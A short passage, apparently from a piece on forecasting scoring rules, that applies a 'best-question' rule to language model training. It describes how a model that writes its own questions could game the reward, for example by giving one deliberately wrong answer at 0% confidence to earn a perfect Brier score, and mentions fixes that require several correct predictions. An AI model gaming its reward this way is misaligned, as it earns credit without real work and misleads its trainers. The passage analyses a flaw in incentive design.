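A language model faces a comparable choice if its training penalizes long searches or reasoning. The best-question rule would then reward it for establishing one answer firmly, but not for further work on the others. If the model also writes its own answers, a single deliberately wrong one at 0% confidence would earn a perfect Brier score for the whole set. A bonus for correctness removes that option, but one easy question would still be enough for a top score. For forecasters who can put separate effort into each question, Li and colleagues point to a later extension that requires several correct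 predictions instead of one.
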